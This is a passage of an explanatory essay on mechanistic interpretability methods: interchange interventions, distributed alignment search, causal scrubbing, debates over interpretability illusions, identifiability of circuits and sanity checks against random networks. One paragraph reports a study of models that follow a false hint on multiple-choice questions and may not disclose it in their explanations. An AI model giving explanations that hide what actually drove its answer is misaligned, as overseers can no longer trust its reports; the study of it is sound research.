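accuracy = swaps with the predicted output ÷ all swaps

If 930 swaps out of 1,000 give the predicted total, the accuracy is 93%. Uninformative pairs can inflate this score. With (2, 1, 9) as the source, for instance, S is 3 in both runs, so the predicted output is still 6 and a swap that does nothing would count as a success. The accuracy also needs to be compared with the score from guessing, which is usually about 50% for true-or-false answers.

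One wrong output refutes the claim that the algorithm, with that alignment, is an exact abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues think perfect matches are unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks, so they use accuracy to measure how well the algorithm approximates the network. Researchers then have to judge how many exceptions to accept in an explanation, much as they do with faithfulness scores for circuits.

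### Finding the right activations

A failed swap may mean that the researcher has the right algorithm but is looking for its variables in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons,

H₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

H₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and it answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs as separate variables and then combines them, and the obvious alignment assigns the first variable to H₁ and the second to H₂.

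With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable should change the answer to "true". In the network, H₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 and H₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is only 1.54 and the answer is still "false". This result counts against the alignment rather than the algorithm, because the two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20°. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the network answers "true", and every other swap works as well.

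Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations by training. The researcher chooses a layer and how many dimensions each variable should occupy. For each pair of inputs, the procedure rotates the activations from both runs, swaps the chosen dimensions, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its computation. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the method also sets aside some dimensions for activity that the algorithm does not cover. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a later version that learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

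Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives four objects, treats them as two pairs, and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are "true", but A, B, C, C is "false". The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair separately and then compares the results. For this algorithm, DAS found a rotation in the first layer with 100% accuracy, while the best result from searching groups of neurons was 60%. Another algorithm, which stores the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end, scored about 50%, no better than guessing. These figures come from the data used to train the rotations, so they may be somewhat too high.

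A perfect score does not establish that the network has computed the variable. In the addition example, suppose the activations assigned to S store a and b separately and a later layer adds them. Swapping those activations still gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This result shows that a and b affect the output through those activations, but not that the network has already added them.

Geiger and colleagues found a real case of this in BERT, an older Google language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found activations that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation let the researchers divide those activations into one part for each word, and swapping these parts worked up to 98% of the time. The model was storing the two words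 rather than the relation between them. When the researchers tried to find the first object in the same way in the network that compares objects, they scored about 50%, so that network seems to store the result of the comparison.

A low score from DAS is also hard to interpret. In that network, the best accuracy for the two comparisons was 57% in the second layer and 50% in the third. This suggests that no rotation of the chosen size isolates the variables in those layers, but the network might still store them in a form that no rotation can separate.

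### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues proposed in 2022, directly tests whether the parts of a network outside the proposed algorithm are irrelevant. An interchange intervention does not, because it leaves everything outside the swapped activations as it was in the base run. In causal scrubbing, the researcher first states which properties of the input matter to each component, then substitutes activations from other inputs wherever they should be interchangeable under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

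For the input (1, 2, 3), the activations assigned to S could come from (0, 3, 8), because a + b is 3 there too. Those assigned to c could come from (7, 7, 3), and activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis could come from any input. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should still be 6. But the activations assigned to S might carry only a, while b reaches the output through activations assumed to be irrelevant. If those activations come from an input where b is 6, the network adds 0, 6 and 3 and gets 9. A large drop in performance over many such replacements refutes the hypothesis.

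However, a cautious hypothesis passes causal scrubbing more easily because it allows fewer replacements. A hypothesis that treats no two activations as interchangeable passes automatically, although it explains nothing. Average performance can hide errors that cancel out, as probably happened with the simpler version of the name circuit. Causal scrubbing also cannot show whether the network stores two numbers separately or has already added them. Replacing activations assigned to S that contain 1 and 2 with ones that contain 0 and 3 leaves the total at 3 in both cases.

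### Swaps that act through a dormant pathway

DAS looks for any direction that gives the predicted outputs, and this may lead it to one that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that copies a number *x* to its output. It has three neurons:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

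The number reaches the output through neuron h₃. Neuron h₁ also contains it but is disconnected from the output. Neuron h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

A swap along a direction *v* of length one changes the activations *h* as follows, where *p* measures how far each run's activations extend along *v*:

*h* → *h* + (*p* in the source run − *p* in the base run) × *v*

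If the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and *v* is the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the swap adds 2 to each of those neurons. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for an input of 5, even though the swap did not change h₃. The swap took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected neuron, h₁, and changed the output through the dormant one, h₂.

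Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The model's choice depends partly on which name came first. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries this information in the layer 8 MLP (counting from zero), an MLP that seems to contribute little to the task. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space are disconnected from the output. For comparison, they also looked for a direction in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows the reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

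| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-mover heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect of the direction in the MLP depended on dimensions that cannot influence the output, and swapping the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful swap there reveals little about what the MLP does.

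They offer the same explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that editing a fact works even in layers that do not seem to store it. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, they closely reproduced the effect of ROME edits with changes along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of these directions, the edits had almost no effect, which suggests that an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

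Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard the directions as facts about how the network represents information. They point out that even h₃ fails the test in the three-neuron network. Without its disconnected part, the direction for h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

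That calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one. With that change, the swap gives 5 and h₃ passes, but so does the direction through the dormant neuron, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The small network illustrates how a dormant pathway can carry a swap, but we can't use it to check whether the test for such pathways works.

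The evidence from GPT-2 is more useful, and the disagreement there is mostly about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar accuracies, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They conclude that DAS found nothing of interest in the MLP, so there was no illusion. They also warn that a large reduction in preference can mean little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often spread a signal over several components, so a component that shifts the preference by half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

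Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to the experiments on facts, in which DAS learned each direction from a single pair of prompts. A direction trained to turn "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair may match only a trivial algorithm, such as "return the answer from the source". They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. Makelov and colleagues did this for the name task, testing on new names, objects and sentence templates, and the direction in the MLP still had its partial effect.

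The remaining disagreement is about what belongs to a mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between h₃ and the dormant pathway in their small network is artificial, since rotating the three neurons would exchange their roles. They also accept that the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, one of which the swap disturbs. They think this is unlikely, because the same reasoning would imply such hidden pairs in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Their case depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as real boundaries in the network. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to know how the model normally chooses a name, which high accuracy alone would not show. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream, which all later layers read, and then checking which components write to the direction it finds and which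 read from it.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues limited DAS to rotations mainly for convenience. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and more flexible maps might find variables that rotations miss. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit the test becomes empty. They allow any map that researchers can reverse, applied to one layer at a time, and make five assumptions:

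- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
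- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, with an accuracy of 100%.

In the proof, the map itself computes the algorithm's values. Since the activations at each layer identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, calculate the value the algorithm would have at that point, and put it in one coordinate, with a record of everything else in the remaining coordinates. After a swap, the reversed map produces activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. For the network that adds three numbers, different maps could make the same layer appear to contain a + b or b + c.

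The theorem guarantees that such maps exist, but not that training can find them. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could by repeating the experiment on comparing pairs of objects, with a small neural network as the map. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, whereas with rotations it had fallen sharply in the later layers. It exceeded 80% even when the network being studied had random weights. The rival algorithm that stores the first object still scored about 50%. The map was probably too small, since it could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but not to 1.28 million.

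They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on completing sentences with names. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B and then chooses the name that should come next. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, had learned the task. When models of any size were given random weights, the complicated maps still matched them perfectly to the algorithm, although these models could not do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave an almost perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem does not cover the matches to models that could not do the task, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

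Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem when they applied DAS to random networks that performed at chance on the comparison task. DAS could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could in networks with far more neurons than inputs. Even a search limited to rotations can exploit random structure if the network has enough of it.

### Justifying a limit on the maps

The obvious repair is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store each piece of information along a direction or in a flat subspace of their activations. Some of Sutter and colleagues' evidence supports this hypothesis. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly in step with the model's skill, as one would expect if the maps captured something the model had learned.

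Linear maps were also better than complicated maps at distinguishing the right algorithm from a rival when the researchers knew the answer. They trained small networks to follow one of two algorithms for the same logical task. One calculates "A and B" and "B and C" and returns true if either is true, while the other calculates "A or C" and returns true if both that result and B are true. For networks trained to follow the first algorithm, linear maps at the right layer scored 100% for that algorithm and about 75% for its rival. For networks trained to follow the second, the scores were 100% and about 65%. Complicated maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms on both sets of networks.

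But a rule that works on networks built to store variables in a simple way may fail on others. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and other studies that suggest some concepts are not represented linearly. They admit that they cannot formally justify their preference for linear maps. These maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task. Researchers who had the same argument about probes never agreed on how complicated a probe should be.

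A better justification would come from how the network uses the information. An attention head begins by multiplying the rescaled residual stream by a table of weights, so it can immediately pick up a variable stored along a direction. An eight-layer map, by contrast, may perform calculations that no part of the network does. For the name task, Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction in the residual stream that most strongly affects which name the name-mover heads attend to, and compared it with the direction DAS found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.78, against about 0.03 for random ones. This is good evidence that the heads use the direction DAS found. Such a check is harder when an MLP reads the variable, because an MLP can decode information that is not stored linearly.

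Researchers can also test whether a map works on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the largest Pythia model on one set of names and tested them on another. Even the complicated maps failed on the random network, but they still scored 100% on the trained one, where linear maps did reasonably well. This suggests that the perfect scores for random networks depended on memorising names. But the test does not show which algorithm is right, because the complicated maps for both logical algorithms also worked on new inputs.

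Another safeguard is to measure the effect the procedure produces when the variable is missing. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied models that followed a false tip about the answer to a multiple-choice question and asked whether they used the tip again when explaining their choice. In one model, a direction fitted to the tip had a clear effect on the explanation, larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence came from the fitting procedure. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the models' use of the tip is "not established", because they might use it in a way the experiment could not detect.

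All these tests require someone to think of the right algorithm first, which is difficult for complex tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) instead tests whether two networks use the same algorithm, without needing to identify it. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour, then measures whether one network's activations resemble the other's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, transformers built to detect permutations by sorting averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with transformers that did it by counting. If the method is reliable, an explanation of a small model could also cover a large one. But the method compares activations through linear maps, so it too depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

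## Whether an explanation must be the only one that fits

Even with sensible limits on how an algorithm may map onto a network, several explanations can pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can single out its value. Suppose every customer at a café buys one coffee and one cake, and the till records only the total, £7. The coffee could be £3 and the cake £4, or the reverse. A thousand more such sales would not settle the prices, but one sale of a coffee on its own would.

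Maxime Méloux and three colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. They point out that researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task without stating the assumption that there is only one.

### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations of one behaviour can both be true if they describe the same process at different levels of detail. For example, "the network adds three numbers" and "the network adds a and b, then adds c" can both be true of the same network. But if the network performs only two additions, "it starts with a + b" and "it starts with b + c" can't both be true.

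Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on either the algorithm or its location. Differences in location are often less serious, because a network can run the same algorithm in two places at once. In that case, each explanation is incomplete rather than false.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

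Méloux and colleagues wanted to find out how many explanations can pass, so they trained networks small enough for a computer to try nearly every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. For each neuron in those circuits, they looked for a logic gate (a simple operation such as AND or OR) that matched its activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

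They then worked in the opposite direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR, searched for neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables, and tested each candidate with interchange interventions. Both algorithms scored 100%, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

A second XOR network, for which the researchers list some of the explanations in full, helps show where such large numbers come from. One of its neurons has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when a single input is 1, and the lowest when both are 1. Interpreting this neuron as a logic gate requires drawing a line between "on" and "off". The neuron computes "not both" if the line is below the middle value and "neither" if it is above. Both interpretations passed. But the neuron gives a graded signal of how many inputs are 1, so the ambiguity comes partly from requiring a yes-or-no description.

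Some of the competing algorithms are also very similar. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this second network, including these two:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

The two formulas are logically equivalent and use the same neurons. They differ only in whether a neuron's signal means "A and B" or its opposite. The other two formulas add a redundant step. All four depend on whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, so someone who grasped any one of them would understand the algorithm about equally well. The disagreement about location is more substantial, since either of two neurons could hold "A or B".

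Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

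These circuits only had to give the right answers on their own, which is a test of faithfulness. Many of them might fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed, which removes the same components from the circuit and the network and compares how they behave. The enumeration therefore shows how little some tests rule out, but not how many explanations would pass every test. Simplicity did not single out one explanation either.

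### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a famous demonstration of false positives in brain imaging, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

A = X

B = X

output = A or B

The output always equals X. There are four possible circuits: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. We test a circuit by setting every component outside it to 0. With A alone, the output is "X or 0", which is X, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. B alone and both together are also perfectly faithful. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1.

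Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components but leaves a tie between A and B. No further rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged.

Interventions on single components do distinguish the cases. When X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0 because it does not include A. The table lists all the cases in which the intervention changes a component's value.

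| Test | Network | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components is always right. Wang and colleagues' criteria led to the same conclusion for a model with two identical subcircuits.

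Philosophers call this overdetermination, when two causes are each enough to produce the effect. It differs from self-repair by backup heads because B does exactly the same thing whether or not A is present. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions will separate the candidates, since some pathways may duplicate each other only on certain inputs.

### Questions, candidates and errors

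*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the example to illustrate a general framework, in which an explanation is a simple model that answers questions about a complicated one. To set an interpretability task, a researcher has to choose three things: the questions and how much weight each gets, the kinds of explanation to allow, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation *e* is then

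error of *e* = weighted average, over the questions, of the difference between the network's answer and *e*'s answer

The task is identifiable if one allowed explanation has a lower error than all the others, not counting those that differ from it only in ways the researcher decided in advance don't matter. Several familiar tests fit this pattern.

| Test | Questions | Allowed explanations | Error |
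|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Does this input have the property? | Simple classifiers | Share of wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output after ablating everything outside the circuit? | Subsets of the network | Difference from the full network's output |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | What is the output after this swap? | Ways to align an algorithm with activations | Share of wrong predictions |

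In this framework, testing more inputs makes the estimate of each error more precise, but it can't break a tie between explanations that give the same answers to every question. Adding new kinds of question can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it, and the interventions on A and B did shrink it. Allowing fewer kinds of explanation can also shrink the set, but then the result depends on having a good reason to exclude the others. If a tie remains, the paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

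The framework doesn't prevent a researcher from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, but if the researcher states the choice, readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a discovery.

### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for competing circuits that complete a sentence with the right name. They trained an on-off switch for each connection, rewarding circuits that chose the right name with as few connections as possible. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

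The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each produced the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. On other common tasks, many of them about grammar, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91% overlapped by 5–11%.

Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for the name task. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them, forming a path from the input through one MLP and one attention head to the output, gave it 86.7% of the time. When the researchers removed these three from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. They conclude that the circuits do not converge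 on a common core, but circuits that share few connections can evidently still depend on the same ones.

Chen and colleagues reply that even this core is not essential. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half that used none of the three. So alternatives to the core exist, but the evidence for them comes from narrower tasks.

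The number of rivals also depends on how strict the test is. In another set of searches, when circuits only had to prefer the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. Chen and colleagues regard the greater overlap as a by-product of the stricter test. One would also expect it if a stricter test eliminates circuits that match only part of what the model does.

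They also prove a theorem about how different circuits can give the same answers. It assumes that each connection *e* adds a separate amount *J*ₑ(*x*) to the model's scores on input *x*, and that two sets of connections with little overlap, *E*₁ and *E*₂, have nearly the same total effect:

|sum of *J*ₑ(*x*) over *E*₁ − sum of *J*ₑ(*x*) over *E*₂| ≤ *δ*

Suppose also that the model's chosen answer always scores at least *γ* higher than any other answer, and that reducing the model to either circuit changes no score by more than *δ*. If *δ* is less than *γ*/2, both circuits choose the same answers as the model. The top score can fall by at most *δ* and any other score can rise by at most *δ*, so the lead shrinks by at most 2*δ*. With a lead of 1.0 and changes of up to 0.4, the model's chosen answer still leads by at least 0.2.

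A counting argument suggests why sets with matching effects should exist. There are 120 ways to choose three connections from ten. If their total effects, once rounded, can take only 100 values, at least two choices must have the same rounded effect. Large networks have vastly more choices. However, two matching sets might share most of their connections, and the theorem only assumes that there are matching sets with little overlap. The assumption that effects simply add up is also doubtful when more than 95% of the connections are missing. The theorem shows how rival circuits could arise, but the experiments are better evidence that such circuits exist.

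### Separate groups of neurons within one mechanism

Groups of neurons that do not overlap can still belong to a single mechanism. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the models prefer the intermediate answer to the right one for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

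Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, with non-overlapping subsets that also did |
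|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Such subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 points, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-point threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

Separate groups of neurons could each reverse the answer because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 point. If the lead is 3, any four neurons can reverse it, so the 12 can be split into three groups that are each sufficient. If the lead is 8, it takes nine neurons to reverse it, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the size of the lead differs. Separate groups that can each change an answer are therefore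 poor evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Researchers disagree about whether different circuits that perform the same task are different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues describe them as competing mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the circuits they found for another task share one mechanism. In that task, a model sees a series of random words, then sees part of it again and has to continue it. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using separate sets of examples made from rarer and more common words.

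Most of the apparent difference between the models' circuits for rare and common words came from the search used to find them. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by only 36.6% on average, but repeated searches with words of the same frequency produced circuits that overlapped by only 38.5%.

The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. Connections found for only one range of word frequencies improved accuracy on words outside that range by 81–97% as much as on words within it. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped activations between runs on rarer and more common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both runs used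 words of similar frequency.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests detected the difference in the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. The tests could still have missed differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that the search found many descriptions of one mechanism.

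Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that this holds generally. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model if they used the same software with different but defensible settings. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings on the name task in GPT-2 small, varying the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, among other things. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

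A program converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how large the circuit is. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Much of the disagreement was about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the statements still differed about the layers for 27.1% of pairs. The rate was 38.2% for random circuits, so the circuits being tested were informative but unreliable.

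Mahale also checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same sentences. Pairs agreed 60% of the time, but two circuits that are each right on 70% of sentences would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

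That conclusion is too strong as a reply to the work on Pythia. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections and were right about half the time, no better than guessing, so they are failed explanations rather than equally good rivals. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed with each other on 92% of sentences. Their kappa was still low, but at that accuracy kappa mostly measures whether two circuits make the same few mistakes.

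One of Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests has a similar weakness. Their circuits for the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. But circuits with the same average accuracy (88–96%) would agree on about 79–92% by chance, so their case depends on the other experiments.

Both studies could be right about what they tested. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, whereas Mahale changed the method, including the type of ablation, which partly determines what a circuit has to do. A researcher who finds two different circuits therefore has to test whether they work the same way, because how much they overlap doesn't show this on its own.

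### Does understanding require a unique explanation?

One argument that it does has four premises:

1. To understand how a network does something, a person has to grasp a correct explanation of the mechanism.
2. Two incompatible explanations cannot both be correct.
3. If both pass all the available tests equally well, the person has no good reason to prefer either.
4. A person who accepts one without good reason does not understand the mechanism, even if the guess happens to be right.

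It follows that people understand a mechanism only if the evidence singles out one explanation. Premise 4 is open to doubt, because someone who guesses the right explanation could still use it to predict what the network will do. But that person would have no way to tell whether they had understood the mechanism or made a mistake.

Realists, who think a network has a particular mechanism for researchers to discover, can accept the argument and treat a tie as a reason to look for more evidence. Interpretability researchers can collect such evidence more easily than most scientists because they can intervene on any part of a network. Realism also allows for redundancy. In the example with A and B, the correct explanation is that the network has two pathways, and the right interventions establish this. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would require an explanation to account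 for all the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

However, experiments may not be able to decide between some explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agreed about every possible intervention, no experiment on the network could separate them. A realist would then have to argue that they are the same explanation in different words, or accept that we can't know which is true.

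Pluralists think that a network can have several good explanations because people ask different questions about it. They can accept premise 2 but deny that it applies very often, since many apparent rivals describe different levels or leave out different details. This is a good reply when one researcher describes neurons and another describes features, but it doesn't help with the small logic networks, where Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the type of explanation fixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts pluralism about which questions to ask, but treats how well each explanation answers a given question as a matter of fact.

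Pragmatists reject premise 1, or at least doubt that it matters. They judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the network, so they see no harm in two useful explanations fitting equally well. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of the dispute over distributed alignment search this way. The method's defenders argued that the directions it finds are useful for prediction and control, even if critics are right that those directions misrepresent the normal mechanism.

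But such a tie can still cause problems, as undiscovered backup heads do. In the network with A and B, a circuit containing just A or just B predicts the output, yet removing A alone would not stop the network from outputting 1. Pragmatists therefore also need tests to rule out explanations that would lead them to do the wrong thing.

This suggests a weaker requirement than uniqueness. The explanations that survive testing should give the same answers to the what-if questions that someone needs to answer. The four formulas for XOR meet this requirement for someone who wants to know what the network computes on the way to its answer, but not for someone who plans to remove the neuron that holds "A or B", because there are two candidate neurons and the tests so far haven't shown whether the network needs one or both.

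## Checks against random networks, known answers and new predictions

A method that explains a trained network might produce an equally good explanation of one that has learned nothing, and comparing explanations with one another can't reveal this. Researchers can check by applying the method to a null model, a system they know lacks the claimed mechanism. The simplest is a copy of the network with random weights. Researchers can also test the method on a system whose workings they already know, or use an explanation to predict what a network will do on new inputs.

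### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several ways of making these maps. They randomised a trained classifier's weights one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, and made new maps after each step. If a map reflects what the classifier has learned, it should change as the classifier loses that knowledge.

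Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of why a classifier labelled an image "bird", so anyone judging the maps by eye would probably have accepted them. Maps from plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, did depend on the weights.

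Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

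A method that fails this test can still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the images. When an image contains one object, there may be little else for any map to highlight. In new tasks, each image contained several objects, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from the ones it produced for a random network.

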